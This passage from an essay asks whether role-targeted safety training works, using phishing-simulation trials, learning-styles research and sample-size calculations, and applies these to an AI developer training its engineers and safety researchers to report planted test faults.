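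A company can't judge targeted training by watching its own click rate, because the rate also depends on how convincing the fake email is. In the San Diego study, the least convincing email fooled 1.8% of those who received it, and the most convincing, about holiday policy, fooled 30.8%. A company that sent the most convincing email before its new course and the least convincing one afterwards would probably see a sharp drop in clicks even if the course had no effect.

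*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of monthly tests with more than 13,000 emails. The first round went out before any compulsory training, to provide a baseline. Nobody received the same template twice, so people couldn't recognise an old email. But a comparison with the baseline alone can't separate the effect of training from the difficulty of later emails.

Counting the people who improve after a lesson can mislead in the same way. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier experiment by Jansson and von Solms in which 976 users who had reacted insecurely in the first week didn't do so in the second. They may have learned from the lesson, but the same result could also occur without any learning, because most people who click on one fake email don't click on the next.

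The San Diego researchers could tell these explanations apart because their control group received the same emails in the same months. An AI developer that plants faults in its test scripts has the same problem, since some faults are much easier to notice than others, so it should give the targeted and generic groups the same faults.

### Choosing people by their mistakes

Lessons that appear after someone clicks on a fake email are already targeted, because only people who have just made a mistake see them. But this is a poor way to choose who needs training. In the first month at San Diego, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. About 83% of the employees who eventually clicked had passed the first test, and hundreds avoided seven fake emails before falling for the eighth.

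Another option is to focus on people who fail repeatedly. Ho and colleagues describe a study by William Gordon and colleagues in which an organisation required employees who had failed at least five tests in two years to take an intensive course. These employees still failed more often than others in the next five tests.

Comparing repeat clickers with other staff doesn't show whether the targeted training worked. Suppose the repeat clickers failed 40% of tests before the course and 25% afterwards, while other staff failed 10% throughout. The repeat clickers would still be the worst group, even though the course might have cut their failures by more than a third. Their rate might also have fallen to 25% without any course, because people chosen for an unusually bad record tend to do better next time. To measure the course's effect, the organisation would have had to train a random half of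 the repeat clickers and compare them with the other half.

AI developers would probably do better to target training by people's roles than by their past mistakes. An engineer who writes scoring scripts this month will still be writing them next month, whether or not she missed the last fault.

### What learning styles got wrong

There is very little evidence for the idea, held by many teachers, that some pupils are visual learners and others verbal learners, and that each type learns best from lessons in its own style.

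In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues described a proper test of the theory of learning styles. Researchers have to sort people by learning style, randomly assign people of each style to different kinds of lesson, and give everyone the same exam. The theory is right only if people with different styles do best with different kinds of lesson. Few studies had used this design, and several of those that did contradicted the theory.

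An AI developer could test targeted training the same way. It could write one course for product engineers and another for safety researchers, randomly give half of each group the other group's course, and then measure the share of planted faults that people report.

| | Took the engineers' course | Took the researchers' course |
|---|---|---|
| Product engineers | 70% | 60% |
| Safety researchers | 75% | 65% |

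In this invented result, both the engineers and the researchers do better with the engineers' course, so everyone should take it. A company that looked only at the first row would see that the engineers do better with their own course and wrongly conclude that targeting works. Targeting would be justified if the researchers had reported, say, 85% of the faults after their own course.

Better content might improve training for everybody. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also lists an experiment by Matthew Jensen and colleagues in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible to phishing than training based on rules did. Whether the lesson included pictures had no significant effect. Neither the mindfulness training nor the rule-based training was written for a particular staff group.

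The comparison with learning styles is limited because styles concern how to present the same content, while targeting usually changes the content itself. An engineer who doesn't know the reporting channel clearly needs to learn what it is. The warning applies more to finer adjustments, such as giving researchers more equations because they are supposed to like them. They may well like the equations, just as pupils have real preferences between pictures and words, but that doesn't show they will report more faults.

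### Why one company can hardly settle it

An AI developer could try to answer the question with its own staff. The difficulty is that the likely effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each of its two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.2 this gives about 392 people on each course, or 784 in all.

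That calculation assumes that the company assigns each person separately. Colleagues talk, however, and an engineer who has taken the targeted course may explain it to the engineer at the next desk. So it is safer to assign whole teams. Members of a team tend to resemble each other, which means that 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from 20 teams. The required number rises by a factor of

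1 + (team size − 1) × ICC(1)

where ICC(1) is the share of variation that lies between teams. With teams of 20 and an ICC(1) of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and each course needs about 764 people. In whole teams that is 39 on each course, or 1,560 people altogether.

| Assumption | People needed on each course |
|---|---|
| d = 0.2, people assigned separately | 392 |
| d = 0.2, teams of 20, ICC(1) = 0.05 | 764 |
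| d = 0.15, teams of 20, ICC(1) = 0.05 | about 1,360 |
| d = 0.2, teams of 20, ICC(1) = 0.24 | about 2,180 |

The third row uses the effect from the health leaflets. It would take more than 2,700 people, over half the staff of a company the size of Anthropic. The last row uses the ICC(1) from the worked example of five staff groups. Differences between teams in the same function should be smaller than those between the five groups, but nobody knows by how much.

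Small staff groups are the bigger obstacle. If Anthropic divided 119 safety researchers (Glass.ai's disputed count) between two courses, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger, even if it assigned them individually. A company could learn whether targeting helps its staff on average but not whether it helps safety researchers.

Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether somebody clicked, often require even more people. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

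Measuring everyone before training can cut the number of participants needed by about half, if scores before and after training correlate at 0.7 and the analyst adjusts for the first score. For d = 0.2 with separate assignment, that would be about 200 people on each course.

A company that runs a small trial anyway and finds no significant difference shouldn't conclude that the two courses are equally good. Suppose it puts 200 people on each course, has no earlier scores to adjust for, and finds an advantage of 0.1 for the targeted one. That difference isn't significant, because the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction. The true effect could be 0.3, which would be well worth having, or −0.1, which would mean the company paid extra for a worse course.

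### What targeting costs

The first drawback of targeted training is that it singles people out. If only product engineers have to take a course after a poor survey result, everyone learns which group did badly. The engineers may conclude that honest answers bring extra work and give more favorable ones next year, which would raise their score without changing their conduct. A company can reduce this risk by giving every group its own module in the same month, whatever its survey results.

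Phishing tests offer some guidance on how people react to being singled out. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results wouldn't affect their jobs. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees were generally positive about such tests, but also other studies that describe stress and fatigue. Lain's team interviewed 25 employees for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* and concluded that the training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. An engineer who has completed a course called "Safety for Product Engineers" might likewise assume that she now knows everything about safety that is relevant to her.

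Separate courses can also leave staff with less shared vocabulary. Product engineers and safety researchers may already mean different things by "incident", and learning from different examples could widen that difference. This matters because reports of a failed test have to pass between these groups to reach the people who can stop a launch.

The third drawback is upkeep. Suppose each module takes 200 hours a year to keep up to date. That is 12 minutes per person for a group of 1,000, but five hours per person for a group of 40, which is more time than most of them would spend on the course. An out-of-date module may be worse than none if it sends people to a reporting page that has moved.

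Targeting can also save time. Suppose a company's 5,000 employees each take a two-hour general course every year, and half of it is irrelevant to each person. That wastes 5,000 hours a year. Maintaining six targeted modules, at 200 hours each, would take 1,200 hours. On these assumptions, the company should target its training even if people learn the same amount from the shorter course as from the longer one.

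An obvious compromise is a shared core course plus a short module for each role, much like the approach in NIST's guidance for federal agencies. The core would use the same words for everyone to cover what they all need to know, such as what counts as an incident, where to report it and who can stop a launch. It could include an exercise in which engineers, researchers and an executive pass a failed test from one group to the next. Very small groups could talk with an experienced colleague instead of taking a module.

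This is sensible, but none of the trials above tested it. Comparing staff who take the core and a module with staff who take only the core would again compare more training with less. In a fair test, the comparison group would take the core and then spend the same amount of extra time on general safety exercises.
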